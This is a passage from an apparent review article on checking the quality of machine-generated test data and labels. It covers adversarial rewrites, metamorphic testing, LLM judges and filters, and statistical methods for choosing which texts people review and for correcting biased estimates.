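The paper gives only the standard formula for Pearson's correlation and does not state whether the researchers grouped the texts, so this remains an inference. Other results in the paper support it. On the MNLI sentence pairs, a measure based on how strongly the classifier's internal units respond to a text had a correlation of 0.90 with human ratings but an AUC of 0.56, barely better than guessing. A few extreme texts could also inflate a correlation, but they are unlikely to do so for several measures on several datasets.

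The 0.922 is also an average of five correlations, one per dataset. In the published table they range from 0.85 to 0.98 and average 0.914, slightly below the figure in the text. The AUC varies more, from 0.84 on Yelp reviews to 0.63 on pairs of questions. On the question pairs, a simple count of the classifier units that the altered text newly activated had an AUC of 0.76, higher than AEON's.

If the correlation across single texts were 0.92, each human rating combined with the score would be worth up to 6.5 ratings without it. At 0.52, it would be worth at most about 1.4. A team that relied on the higher figure when the lower one applied would collect far too few ratings.

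### Sentences rewritten by large language models

Large language models avoid many of the clumsy errors that word-swapping programs make, and recent test generators use them for that reason. In *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) used simple rules and a language model, Hermes 2, to alter inputs in 36 ways. Metamorphic testing needs no labels because it checks expected relations between answers, for instance that a question and its paraphrase should get the same answer, and reports a failure when a model breaks one. They ran about 560,000 tests on GPT-4, Llama 3 and Hermes 2, and 18% reported a failure.

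Three of the researchers then checked 967 of the reported failures by hand and found that 62% were real. The other 38% were false alarms, most often caused by faulty changes to the input. For example, when asked to misspell a word in "What is the capital of Chile?", Hermes 2 changed "capital" to "apitpul", which few readers would recognize. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026), a later summary of the project, also lists paraphrases that change the meaning. Other false alarms came from the automatic comparison of answers, which could treat two differently worded replies as different answers when both meant "unknown".

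The false-alarm rate of 38% is close to the 44% Huang and colleagues found for word swaps, but the two are not directly comparable. Cho and colleagues included tests in which the change was supposed to alter the answer. They also sampled equal numbers of failures from each combination of model, task and type of change, so the 62% is not an estimate for all the reported failures. They divided the cases among themselves and reported no measure of agreement.

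Repeating each failed test to see whether it fails again takes less work than human review, but it did not help separate real failures from false alarms. About 21% of the real failures recurred in all ten runs, compared with 23% of all false alarms. If only those recurring failures were kept, about 60% would be real, no better than before. False alarms caused by a faulty input recurred more often, at 46%, because a badly altered question is the same every time and keeps producing the same apparent error.

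*Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues, 2026) reports a more favourable result for language models. People and the language model Llama 3.3 rewrote personal stories to change a lie-detection classifier's answer, with instructions to keep the meaning. A separate group of 349 people then read three-sentence summaries of the original stories and rated how realistically each version followed from its summary. Llama's rewrites scored as well as the originals. The human rewrites scored lower, so the researchers excluded the 70 lowest-rated ones, about 24% of those still in the study, but none of Llama's on these grounds.

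This check was weaker than a direct comparison of the two texts, because a rewrite can follow from a short summary and still omit or invent details that the summary doesn't mention. In one published example, Llama left out what time the narrator picked up a niece and added a remark about "lasting memories". All of Llama's rewrites were kept based on the average rating for the whole group, so individual rewrites with low ratings stayed in. The raters also could not check the label, because nobody can tell from reading a story whether it happened.

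Preserving a text's meaning does not always preserve its label. Morris and colleagues give the example of a task that classifies text as modern or early modern English, where changing "why" to "wherefore" keeps the meaning but makes the label wrong. The lie-detection classifier was also sensitive to style. When Pfründer and colleagues asked Llama to paraphrase the stories, without mentioning deception, the classifier labeled the new versions "truthful" for 35% of the stories it had correctly identified as deceptive.

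Labels are much more likely to stay correct when the permitted changes are narrow. *EST-PRM* (2026) altered step-by-step solutions to mathematics problems to test programs that grade such reasoning. Three graduate researchers checked 500 altered solutions without knowing which kind of change each contained, and they agreed well (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.82). Padding a solution with extra steps left the final answer unchanged in 99.2% of cases and the reasoning valid in 96.4%. The project still removed 313 of its 5,000 altered solutions as invalid, mostly because reordering steps had broken the links between them.

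Audits on this scale are still uncommon for newer attack methods. *Q-FAKER* (2025), in which a language model writes the adversarial text, used four human evaluators. *LBA* (2026) used GPT-4o to assess the output of five word-swapping methods. GPT-4o judged only 61 to 66% of the altered film reviews to be consistent with their labels and 28 to 38% to be fluent.

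## How reliable automatic label checks are

Developers often use a second model to look for wrong labels. The model predicts a label for each text, and a program drops the texts whose predicted label differs from the intended one. In another version, the second model sees the intended label and decides whether the text supports it. Unlike AEON, which compares an altered sentence with its original, these checks don't need an original. But agreement between two models is good evidence of a correct label only if the models tend to make different mistakes.

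### When two models make the same mistake

Suppose a developer asks a model for a course review that criticizes the workload, and the model writes "The workload kept me busy all term". Many readers would consider this neutral. But a checker trained on similar text may associate the phrase with complaints, as the model did, and confirm the label "negative".

The following constructed example compares two checkers on 1,000 texts, 100 of which have wrong labels. Both checkers confirm 95% of the correct labels.

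| Checker | Correct labels confirmed | Wrong labels confirmed | Agreement with intended labels | Wrong labels among texts kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rarely repeats the generator's mistakes | 855 | 10 | 86.5% | 1.2% |
| Often repeats the generator's mistakes | 855 | 60 | 91.5% | 6.6% |

The worse checker agrees with the generator more often and discards fewer texts. A developer with no human labels would probably choose it.

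The risk is greatest when a model checks its own work. In *From Test-Taking to Test-Making*, Roemmele and Gordon (2024) had 11 models write questions in the style of COPA, a test of common-sense reasoning. Each question describes an event and offers two possible causes or results, one intended to be more plausible. When Llama 2 70B answered its own questions, it chose the intended answer 85.8% of the time. People who reviewed 300 of those questions found only 46.3% valid. Even if the model had chosen the intended answer for every valid question, about 46% of the questions that passed this self-check would have been invalid.

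The human standard was strict, because an expert had to approve each question and two other people then both had to choose the intended answer. But some of the faults were obvious. One question, written by the smaller Llama 2 7B, asked for the more plausible result of opening an envelope, and its intended answer was "We found $1,000 inside" rather than "We found nothing". Across the 11 models, those that did better on the original COPA test also answered their own questions more consistently and wrote more valid ones. Self-agreement may therefore help to compare generators, even though it is a poor way to approve single questions.

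### Which judge comes closest to people

Using a different model as the checker should reduce shared errors. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Truth or Twist?*, tested this on counterfactuals, which are texts changed as little as possible so that a different label becomes correct. The usual measure of success is the label flip rate:

label flip rate = texts whose new label differs from the original label / all rewritten texts

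A judge assigns the new label, so the flip rate depends on which judge the researchers choose. Five models from the Qwen and Llama families rewrote news items, film reviews and SNLI sentence pairs using two prompting methods, which produced 30 sets of texts. Seven judges estimated the flip rate for each set, and the researchers compared these estimates with the rate based on human judgments.

For each type of judge, Wang and colleagues divided the number of times it came closest to the human rate by the number of times it was furthest away. The last column below is the average gap in percentage points, calculated from the differences they published for all 30 sets.

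| Judge | Times closest ÷ times furthest | Average gap |
|---|---|---|
| The generator itself | not given | about 28 |
| Another model from the same family | not given | about 27 |
| A version of the generator trained on a stronger model's output | 0.83 | about 29 |
| Unrelated model, trained on the same dataset | 0.54 | about 33 |
| Unrelated model, not trained on the dataset | 2.17 | about 29 |

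Unrelated models that have not been trained on the dataset are the best judges by the researchers' measure, but their average gap is no smaller than that of generators judging their own texts. One reason is that Mistral Large, one of the two such models, was often closest to people on film reviews but furthest from them on all five sets of sentence pairs produced with one prompting method. Judges trained on the dataset do worst on both measures.

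Those judges were also among the best at labelling ordinary texts. BERT, trained on the news dataset, scored about 95% on unaltered news items, higher than any other judge. But on one set of rewritten news items, it classified 35% of the labels as flipped, while people classified 80% as flipped. A classifier trained on normal articles may rely on words left over from the original. In one example from the study, a model rewriting a baseball report as business news added phrases such as "stock market" but left in the pitcher and both teams. Such a text has no clearly correct label, so neither a judge nor a person can be expected to classify it reliably.

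Wang and colleagues report that even the optimal judge differed from people by an average of 22.78 points, and conclude that the process still needs human involvement. The size of the gap is uncertain because the human figures have problems of their own:

- People labelled only 45 texts from each set. A flip rate of 60% measured on 45 texts has a margin of error of about 14 points.
- The study had 90 participants who labelled 15 texts each, which makes 1,350 judgments. Two judgments for every text in all 30 sets would require 2,700.
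- According to the participants, every one of the 450 sentence pairs had changed its label. This is surprising given that their agreement across the study was only moderate (Cohen's kappa 0.55). The researchers suggest that the inserted keywords swayed them.

The flip rate is also lenient when there are more than two labels. SNLI has three, so if a program is meant to change "entailment" to "contradiction" and the result is "neutral", it counts as a flip even though the new label is not the intended one. Someone choosing labels at random would report a flip two-thirds of the time.

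A judge and people can also find the same rate of flips but disagree about which texts flipped. Suppose each finds 60 flips among 100 texts, but only 40 of those flips are in the same texts. The judge and the people then disagree about 40 of the 100 texts. A filter's developers therefore need to compare verdicts text by text.

### Planted errors and real errors

The education-review benchmark, *A Controlled Synthetic Benchmark for Educational Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis*, compares single verdicts. It uses real student reviews in which people had already labelled the topics, such as workload or lecturer quality, and the sentiment towards each. The 1,200 variants of these labels either kept the human labels, reversed a sentiment, or added a topic that the review did not mention. A language model then judged whether the review supported each label.

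The check rejected 89% of the reversed sentiments and 87% of the invented topics, but also 31% of the correct labels. Its precision of 88% depends on how many labels were correct to begin with, which the other results imply was about 56%. The same check would give very different results on better or worse collections:

| Correct labels before the check | Correct labels among those accepted | Correct labels among those rejected |
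|---|---|---|
| 30% | 71% | 13% |
| 56% | 88% | 31% |
| 90% | 98% | 76% |

In the last row, the check raises the share of correct labels from 90% to 98%, but three-quarters of the labels it rejects are correct. A team with a good generator could discard a lot of usable text.

Planted errors may also be easier to detect than the errors a generator makes. The developers tested this by having three people read 300 of the generated reviews. A majority of the readers confirmed that the review mentioned the intended topic in 78.6% of cases in the highest-scoring quarter and 54.6% in the lowest. The automatic score therefore helped predict whether readers would confirm the topic, but 88% would overestimate how often people agree with accepted labels on generated text. Agreement on sentiment was much lower, and across the whole sample, readers found both the intended topic and the intended sentiment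 in only 38% of cases.

The generator and the checker were both OpenAI models, so the developers also tried to rule out shared errors. They repeated the test on the 1,200 variants with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which agreed with people slightly better (kappa 0.62, compared with 0.56 for the OpenAI checker). This shows that the result does not depend on one company's checker. But people had written the reviews in that test, so it did not measure whether an OpenAI checker tends to miss an OpenAI generator's mistakes. That would require comparing both checkers with people on the generated reviews.

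### Why adding more checks may help little

A second check can add little to the first, as the two filters in *PADMÉ* show. To produce labelled pairs of transcripts, a model wrote instructions telling a customer-service agent to perform well, acceptably or badly on a criterion such as friendliness. The agent then handled the same task under two different instructions, and the transcript produced under the instruction to perform better was labelled as the better one. The label could be wrong if the agent ignored its instructions or if the difference was too subtle for people to notice.

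In the human check of 150 pairs described earlier, the first filter alone raised the share of valid labels from 73.3% to 84.2%. The second raised it only to 84.6%, because eight of the ten pairs it rejected were valid.

Shared errors are one possible explanation. The second filter, gpt-oss-120b, had also written the instructions and played the agent in some of the transcripts. It may have detected differences it had specified, even when people could not see them. However, the first filter had also played the agent, and the study did not test filters that had no part in generating the data.

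The human check also covered only first attempts. When a pair failed the filters, the program generated a new one from the same instructions, up to two more times, and 230 of the final 1,000 pairs came from these retries. Each retry gives the filters another chance to accept an invalid pair. Among the 150 checked pairs, the filters kept 40% of the invalid ones and 80% of the valid ones, and rejected 24 invalid and 22 valid pairs. If each replacement were as valid or invalid as the pair it replaced, and the filters performed as before, about 65% of the replacements accepted on the first retry would be valid, but only about 38% of those accepted on the second. About 78% of the final dataset would then be valid, instead of 84.6%. This is only an illustration, but the filters did accept fewer pairs on each retry (68% at first, then 45% and 36%), which suggests that instructions that had produced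 a rejected pair were more likely to produce another.

*SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026) used a much larger panel of 21 judges, which decided by majority vote. The judges were seven models from different developers, each run with three prompts. The team had generated 12,726 product descriptions in four languages, each with a label for whether the text supports a particular value (such as the colour silver), contradicts it or leaves it unknown.

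The panel was worth far fewer than 21 independent opinions. If n judges are equally accurate and the errors of any two have a correlation of c, then

number of independent votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) × c)

The average correlation was 0.36, so the 21 judges were equivalent to 21/(1 + 20 × 0.36), or about 2.6, independent votes. Adding more similarly correlated judges could not raise this above 1/0.36, or about 2.8. Using different models helped more than using different prompts. Three models with one prompt each were right 91.8% of the time, compared with 89.9% for one model with three prompts.

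The majority vote matched the generator's label in 11,310 cases, and the developers accepted those labels without human review. An expert examined the other 1,416 and found that the generator's label was wrong in 946 and right in 470. Replacing all 1,416 labels with the majority vote would have corrected 786 of the 946 wrong labels but introduced 470 new errors. The vote was most useful for identifying which labels the expert should review.

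An expert checked 400 of the accepted labels and overturned 12, or 3.0%. The judges had been split on 300 of these labels and unanimous on 100, and all 12 errors were in split cases. Unanimous votes made up 41% of the accepted labels but only 25% of the sample, and weighting for this difference lowers the error rate to about 2.4%. Finding no errors in 100 unanimous cases is encouraging, but it is still compatible with a true error rate of up to 3% in such cases.

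A second expert, who could not see the vote or the first expert's verdicts, overturned five of the 400. The paper reports that the experts disagreed on only five cases, but if one overturned 12 and the other five, they must have disagreed on at least seven. Both experts were also researchers on the project. The estimate of 2.4% is therefore approximate, although both found few errors.

### How a balanced sample can inflate recall

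A team can estimate a filter's recall by reading both rejected and accepted texts. But the estimate can be far too high if rejected texts make up a larger share of the sample than of the whole collection.

Cho and Lee (2026), in *RARE*, generated questions for testing search systems on financial reports, patents and laws. A language model, GPT-5 Nano, discarded unsuitable facts in one stage and flawed questions in a later one. To validate it, eight researchers judged 480 items, 240 from each stage. Half of the items were ones the model had passed, and half were ones it had flagged as faulty. The results for the first stage were:

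| | Faulty according to people | Sound according to people | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 69 | 51 | 120 |
| Passed | 8 | 112 | 120 |

The filter caught 69 of the 77 faulty items, a recall of 89.6%. This describes a collection in which the filter flags half of all items, because that is how the researchers built the sample. For any other collection, the two rows need different weights. If f is the share of all items that the filter flags, a is the share of flagged items that are faulty and b is the share of passed items that are faulty, then

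recall = (f × a) / (f × a + (1 − f) × b)

Of the 120 flagged items, 69 were faulty (a = 57.5%), and of the 120 passed items, 8 were faulty (b = 6.7%). Suppose the same 240 verdicts had come from a filter that flags only 20% of items. Out of 1,000 items, it would flag 200, of which 115 would be faulty, and pass 800, of which about 53 would be faulty. It would therefore catch 115 of about 168 faulty items, a recall of about 68%.

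| Share of all items flagged | Recall implied by the same 240 verdicts |
|---|---|
| 50% | 90% |
| 43% | 87% |
| 20% | 68% |
| 5% | 31% |

Cho and Lee report that between 55.6 and 58.0% of the facts in the three specialist collections passed the first stage, so the filter flagged about 43%. The corrected recall is therefore about 87%, which is close to the published figure only because this filter is unusually strict.

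The estimate also depends heavily on the eight faulty items found in the sample of 120 passed items. With a sample of that size, the true fault rate among passed items could be from about 3.4% to 12.6%. For the filter that flags 20% of items, that uncertainty alone would put recall between about 53% and 81%.

The paper also states that only 4.2% of the 480 items were faulty ones that the model had passed. For anyone using the filtered items, the relevant figure is the share of passed items that were faulty, which was 20 out of 240 (8.3%) overall and 10% for questions alone. A later step chose the best of the surviving questions, so the finished benchmark may contain fewer faults. Nearly half of the flagged questions (59 of 120) were sound and did not need to be rejected.

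The same formula gives a less favorable result for the SynthAVE panel. The panel contested 11.1% of labels, and 66.8% of those were wrong. About 270 of the labels it accepted were also wrong, an error rate of 2.4%, so it found about 78% of all the errors. Scarinci and colleagues report a recall of 95.2% and a precision of 98.0% for detecting bad labels. Those figures are hard to reconcile with their counts, since a third of the labels the panel contested were right.

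### What a validation should sample and report

A useful validation starts with random samples of both accepted and rejected texts from the generator's actual output. If the program retries failed texts, the accepted sample has to include retries that passed. Adding planted errors can show which kinds of mistake a check detects, but not how often the generator makes them.

The people who read the sample should not see the intended label or the automatic verdict. At least two of them should read each text so that the team can measure how often they disagree. In the RARE study, eight researchers judged 60 items each, with one reader per item, so the results include no measure of how consistent their judgments were.

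The report should give the number of texts in each of the four groups (accepted or rejected, right or wrong) and the share of the whole collection that the filter rejected. Readers can then work out precision and recall and reweight them if necessary, which they cannot do from a single accuracy or agreement figure.

The sample of accepted texts usually needs to be large. Suppose a check flags 1,000 of 10,000 texts and 600 of those have wrong labels. For recall to be at least 90%, at most about 67 of the 9,000 accepted texts can have wrong labels, an error rate of about 0.74%. To show this with 95% confidence, people would have to read about 400 accepted texts and find no wrong labels. Reading 100 and finding none would show only that recall was at least about 69%.

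Label checks work best when the answer is stated in the text. SynthAVE's judges did well partly because they only had to compare a value with a product description, where a phrase like "Silver Finish" states the colour. They did worse on contradictions, missing 13% of them. The education-review check agreed better with people on a collection of short passages (kappa 0.62) than on one made up mostly of single sentences (0.51), probably because longer texts give more evidence for each label. The rewritten news items in *Truth or Twist?* were much harder to judge because they contained evidence for both the old label and the new one.

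A check can also be good enough for choosing training data but not for building a test set. A classifier can tolerate some wrong labels in training, whereas every wrong label in a test set can cause a false alarm. The education benchmark study trained classifiers on different parts of its generated data and tested them on real student reviews. Training on the 5,000 reviews with the highest automatic scores gave a mean squared error for sentiment of 0.356, compared with 0.411 for 5,000 random reviews. Using all 10,000 gave 0.351, so filtering halved the training data without making the classifier noticeably worse. The 2,500 lowest-scoring reviews gave an error of 0.710.

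The size of a panel's majority can also show which labels need human review. In SynthAVE, the majority vote was right 98.8% of the time when more than 85% of the judges agreed without being unanimous, but only 65.1% of the time when no label won half the votes. Only 1.4% of the products had such a split vote, so an expert could review all of them much faster than the whole dataset.

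## Experiments on choosing which texts people review

The savings calculated earlier assume that people read a random sample. Researchers have also tested whether a team that has time to read only a fixed number of texts learns more by choosing them deliberately. It often does, but a selection rule that helps rank several text generators can badly distort an estimate of how good their texts are.

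### What each rule is meant to achieve

| Rule | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Lowest score first | Find as many bad texts as possible |
| Greatest disagreement between scores | Settle the cases in which the automatic verdict is least certain |
| Greatest variance across systems | Find inputs that show which systems are better |
| Greatest diversity | Avoid having people read several nearly identical texts |
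| Random choice | Estimate the quality of the whole collection without bias |

The rules can pick entirely different texts. In this constructed example, systems A, B and C each translate the same 1,000 sentences, and an automatic metric scores every translation from 0 to 1. A has the highest average score over all 1,000 sentences, followed by B and then C. The table shows four of the sentences.

| Sentence | Scores of A, B and C | Average | Variance | Similarity of the translations |
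|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.32, 0.28, 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.0003 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.90, 0.70, 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.027 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 0.20, 0.50, 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.060 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 0.81, 0.80, 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.0001 | 0.4 |

Of these four sentences, the lowest-score-first rule picks sentence 1, the greatest-variance rule picks sentence 3 and the diversity rule picks sentence 4. Another rule, consistency, picks sentence 2, because it is the only sentence whose scores rank the three systems in the same order as the whole collection does.

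Disagreement can arise between several scores or between one judge's answers to different prompts. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, prompt an LLM judge five times, each time with example verdicts from a different person, and average the results. If these simulated annotators disagree too much, a stronger model takes over. If the strongest model's simulated annotators also disagree too much, the procedure gives no verdict. The procedure sets the threshold using comparisons that people have already labelled, 500 in the main experiment.

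GPT-4 Turbo alone agreed with people on 76 to 79% of pairs of summaries. When Jung and colleagues set a target of 90% agreement, their procedure met it in 91% of runs but judged only 56% of the pairs. A team using the procedure to direct human review would have to read the other 44%, and would never see the pairs on which every simulated annotator made the same mistake.

### Choosing texts to rank systems

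The most detailed comparison of selection rules is by Zouhar, Cui and Sachan (2025), in *How to Select Datapoints for Efficient Human Evaluation of NLG Models?* Their aim was to find a small set of inputs on which human ratings would rank the systems in nearly the same way as ratings of the full test set. They tested the four rules in the example above and a fifth that comes from the design of school examinations, item response theory. It predicts the score of a system with ability θ on a given input as

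predicted score = c / (1 + exp(−a × (θ − b)))

where b is the input's difficulty, c is the highest achievable score and a is its discrimination, or how sharply the score rises with ability. Take two systems whose abilities are 0.5 below and 0.5 above the difficulty, and let c be 1. With a discrimination of 1, their predicted scores are 0.38 and 0.62. With a discrimination of 4, they are 0.12 and 0.88, so the input separates the systems much more clearly. The rule picks the inputs with the highest product of difficulty and discrimination.

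The translation data came from the 2023 WMT competition and covered nine language pairs, with 12 to 17 systems and between 509 and 1,120 source texts for each pair. People had already rated all the translations, so the researchers could simulate rating only 5 to 50% of the texts and compare the resulting ranking with the full one. The selectors used scores from the automatic metric MetricX-23. The summarization data came from SummEval, a collection of human-rated summaries of 100 texts, and the selectors used scores from an LLM judge.

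The experiments used soft pairwise accuracy to measure success. For each pair of systems, a statistical test produces a p-value that is close to 0 or 1 if the ratings clearly favour one system and close to 0.5 if they don't. The accuracy is 1 minus the average gap between the p-values from the full data and those from the subset. If the full data give 0.02 for a pair and the subset gives 0.10, that pair scores 0.92. Swapping two nearly equal systems therefore lowers the accuracy only slightly, while reversing a clear result lowers it much more.

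| Rule | Soft pairwise accuracy, translation | Share of the random budget needed, translation | Share of the random budget needed, summaries | Error in systems' average ratings, translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 91.6% | 100% | 100% | 0.008 |
| Lowest average score | 92.6% | 85% | 74% | 0.055 |
| Greatest variance | 93.0% | 81% | 83% | 0.046 |
| Consistency | 93.4% | 71% | 71% | 0.031 |
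| Diversity | 93.0% | 77% | 89% | 0.036 |
| Difficulty × discrimination | 92.6% | 87% | 99.5% | 0.028 |

On both tasks, the consistency rule needed about 70% as many texts as random sampling to reach the same accuracy. For example, about 142 texts chosen by the rule would give the same accuracy as 200 chosen at random. The paper's abstract says that about 70% of the test data gives the same result as all of it, but the figure comes from a comparison with random samples. The chosen subsets came closer to the full ranking than random ones did, but did not fully reproduce it.

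An improvement of 1.8 percentage points in accuracy can save so many ratings because accuracy rises slowly as a sample grows. The improvement is also an average over very uneven results. On the English–Czech data from 2024, choosing texts by diversity gave 92.1% accuracy and random choice gave 90.3%, but choosing by variance gave only 87.0%. On the Czech–English data from 2022, random choice did best, with 84.7%, and choosing the texts with the lowest scores did worst, with 73.9%.

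The selectors also depend on a good metric. With BLEU or chrF, which compare strings of words or characters, selection was no better than random choice and sometimes worse. Zouhar and colleagues recommend variance or consistency if a reliable metric is available and diversity if not, since diversity only requires comparing the outputs with one another. They also trained a model to predict from the source text alone how diverse the translations would be, which is useful for designing a test before any system has translated the texts. This method needed 79% of the budget that random selection needed, but it only works on texts similar to the model's training data.

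Counting texts can overstate the saving, because texts with low scores tend to take people longer to rate (a correlation of 0.33). When the researchers fixed the total estimated rating time instead of the number of texts, random choice rose to 93.9%, probably because favouring short texts leaves time to rate more. The best selector reached 94.8%, so its lead over random choice halved.

### Selecting in stages

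An earlier method, constrained active sampling, uses people's first ratings to choose which texts to rate next. Ruan, Pu and colleagues (*Better than Random*, 2024) designed it because random samples gave unstable rankings of systems. When they drew five random samples from each of 16 datasets, the ranking changed between samples in 87.5% of the datasets.

The method first ranks all the texts by an automatic score, divides the ranking into equal buckets and picks one text from each, so that the sample covers every level of quality. If a pick repeats too much wording from texts already in the sample, the program looks for a less repetitive one in the same bucket. People rate these texts, and a model learns to predict their ratings from eight automatic scores. The program then ranks the remaining texts by predicted rating and repeats the process. In the main experiment it did this five times,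 adding 10% of the dataset each time.

When people rated half of each dataset, the method's rankings had an average Kendall correlation of 0.83 with the full human rankings, compared with 0.68 for random samples. (The correlation is 1 if the order is identical and −1 if it is reversed.) The method also identified the best system in 93% of cases, compared with 76% for random samples.

Later evidence is less favourable. When Zouhar and colleagues tested the method on the 2023 translation data, its soft pairwise accuracy was 91.2%, slightly below the 91.6% for random choice. The original results hint at the same problem. With four equal stages instead of five, the correlation was 0.76, and with six it was 0.72. Because the method's advantage depends so much on the number of stages, part of it may be due to luck. On the translation datasets, Ruan and colleagues also found the best system slightly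 less often with their method (80%) than with random samples (87%), although there were only five sets of translation ratings.

The method also has a practical drawback, since the program must wait for ratings before choosing more texts. Zouhar and colleagues' selectors produce the whole list at the start, and reviewers can stop wherever the budget runs out.

### Choosing texts to test a judge

A team may also need human ratings to find out how well an LLM judge agrees with people. Unell, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Metric Match*, choose texts for this purpose by using other language models as stand-ins for the human raters. The procedure has four steps:

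1. The judge and several other models score every text.
2. A program measures the agreement between the judge and the other models across the whole collection.
3. It draws 20 random subsets and measures the same agreement in each.
4. People rate the subset whose agreement is closest to that of the whole collection.

If agreement between models is 0.70 overall and 0.55, 0.71 and 0.82 in three of the subsets, the program ranks the 0.71 subset first of the three because it is closest to the overall figure. The reasoning is that if agreement between models is typical in a subset, agreement between the judge and people should be typical there too.

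The experiments used five judges and 15 sets of human ratings covering 300 texts each, with 5 to 50 texts selected for review. Compared with random sampling, choosing the texts lowered the average error in the estimated agreement by 18.7% and took 32.5% fewer ratings to reach the same error. In one medical example, it cut the number of ratings needed from 50 to 25, which would save about $1,042 if an expert costs $500 an hour and spends five minutes on each text.

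In a single trial, however, Metric Match was closer to the truth than a random sample only 53.8% of the time. The 18.7% reduction in average error is small compared with the random variation between samples, so a team that runs one study has only slightly better than even odds of benefiting. With 50 ratings, the method was closer in about half of the single trials.

Unell and colleagues give up the guarantee of an unbiased estimate in exchange for a smaller typical error. This can instead increase the error if the other models are poor substitutes for human raters. On some datasets the method did worse than random selection, which the researchers attribute to choosing subsets that were typical for the models but not for the human raters.

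### How selection biases an average, and how weighting repairs it

As with the ranked review queue described earlier, the error rate among deliberately chosen texts is not the rate in the whole collection, but weighting can correct it. Take a constructed collection of 1,000 texts. An automatic score is low for 200 of them, of which 60 have wrong labels, and high for 800, of which 40 have wrong labels. The true error rate is 10%. A team has time to read 100 texts and concentrates on the low scores, choosing at random within each group:

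| | Low score | High score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texts in the collection | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |
| Texts that people read | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Chance of selection | 0.30 | 0.05 | – |
| Wrong labels found, on average | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Texts that each one stands for | 3.33 | 20 | – |
| Estimated wrong labels in the collection | 60 | 40 | 100 |

The plain average is 20 wrong labels in 100 texts, or 20%, twice the true rate. To repair it, the team gives each text a weight of 1 divided by its chance of selection. A low-scoring text had a chance of 0.30 and so stands for 3.33 texts, while a high-scoring one had a chance of 0.05 and stands for 20. The weighted total is 18 × 3.33 + 2 × 20 = 100 wrong labels in 1,000 texts, or 10%. In general, if yᵢ is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, πᵢ is the text's chance of selection and N is the size of the collection, then

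estimated error rate = (1/N) × sum of yᵢ/πᵢ over the texts people read

The correction fails if some texts have no chance of selection. Suppose the team reads all 200 low-scoring texts, finds 60 wrong labels, and reads none of the high-scoring texts. The weight for a high-scoring text would be 1/0, which is undefined. The overall error rate could be anywhere from 6%, if every unread label is right, to 86%, if every one is wrong. No formula can narrow this range using the 200 verdicts without an assumption about the unread texts.

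Giving high-scoring texts a tiny chance of selection makes the estimated error rate right on average, but a single study could still be far off. If the team also reads eight of the 800 high-scoring texts, each represents 100 texts. About two times in three, none of the eight has a wrong label and the estimate is 6%. If one does, the estimate is 16%. A team that wants both to find errors and to estimate their rate therefore needs to reserve a reasonable part of its budget for high-scoring texts.

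Zouhar and colleagues' selectors take the texts at the top of a list, so texts below the cut-off have no chance of selection. This explains the last column of their results, where choosing the lowest-scoring texts made the error in systems' average ratings about seven times as large as choosing at random did. This error matters less for ranking systems, as long as selection lowers every system's average by a similar amount.

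Using automatic scores to choose which texts people review can bias a comparison between systems. If a team picks the inputs on which one system scores badly and then compares that system with others, the test is unfairly hard for it. A system may also fail on a type of text that the metric rates highly. People would then never read those failures, and the system would rank too high. Zouhar and colleagues list this as a main limitation of their approach.

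### A filter placed ahead of reviewers

A filter can also be used to choose which texts people review. In *Identifying Fairness Issues in Automatically Generated Testing Content*, Stowe, Longwill and colleagues (2024) built one for Educational Testing Service, which develops standardized tests. GPT-4 had written passages for an English proficiency test, and the filter was meant to remove unsuitable ones before experts reviewed the rest. A passage was unsuitable if it required knowledge other than English, such as familiarity with Taylor Swift's Eras Tour, or could upset test takers, for instance by mentioning someone in hospital with Covid-19.

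The dataset has 601 passages, of which experts marked 118 as unsuitable. It includes only passages that reviewers had already rejected for some reason, because the company could not publish the ones it had accepted. The results therefore don't show how often the filter would flag a passage good enough to use.

The best method gave GPT-4 a list of topics to avoid and a few examples, and had it revise the instructions after each mistake. The abstract reports an F1 score of 0.79, but the detailed results give 0.77. F1 combines precision and recall:

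F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

On a test set of 48 passages, half of them unsuitable, precision was 0.85 and recall 0.71. The filter therefore caught 17 of the 24 unsuitable passages and wrongly flagged three of the 24 others. In a collection of 1,000 passages of which 200 are unsuitable, the same rates would produce this result:

| | Unsuitable | Suitable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
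| Flagged | 142 | 100 | 242 |
| Passed to reviewers | 58 | 700 | 758 |

Reviewers would have fewer passages to read, and the share of unsuitable ones would fall from 20% to about 8%. But if the program deleted the flagged passages, 100 suitable ones would be lost without anyone seeing them. Showing reviewers the flags would avoid this loss, though flags can sway their judgment.

Most of the remaining errors were passages that required outside knowledge. Across both of the study's test sets, the best method caught only 24% of these, compared with 59% of the passages that could upset people. DeBERTa, a small classifier, caught 8% and 75% respectively. Upsetting topics such as accidents and disease are easy to list, but a reference to a local holiday, harmless in most writing, is a fault in a test of English. Reviewers who check the passages that such a filter accepts should look especially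 carefully for ones that require outside knowledge.

The filter also failed on types of passage it had not been developed on. Among conversations and written requests, it caught only two of 15 unsuitable passages, for an F1 of 0.22. No method Stowe and colleagues tried exceeded an F1 of 0.50 on these types. A team that adds a new type of passage would need a new audit sample before relying on the filter.

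### When the most informative items are the worst labelled

Selection can also concentrate wrong labels. Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RankJudge*, generated test items for comparing LLM judges. Each item is a pair of conversations with an AI assistant about the same document, and one conversation contains a planted flaw. A judge has to identify the better conversation, the turn with the flaw and the type of flaw. The researchers tested 21 judges and used the results to estimate a strength for each judge, θⱼ, and a difficulty for each pair, θ_q:

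probability that the judge is right = θⱼ / (θⱼ + θ_q)

Suppose two good judges have strengths of 9 and 3. On an easy pair with a difficulty of 1, they are right 90% and 75% of the time, a gap of 15 points. On a harder pair with a difficulty of 5, they are right 64% and 38% of the time, a gap of 27 points. Hard pairs are therefore better for telling strong judges apart. But a pair with a wrong label also looks hard, because a judge that answers correctly is marked wrong.

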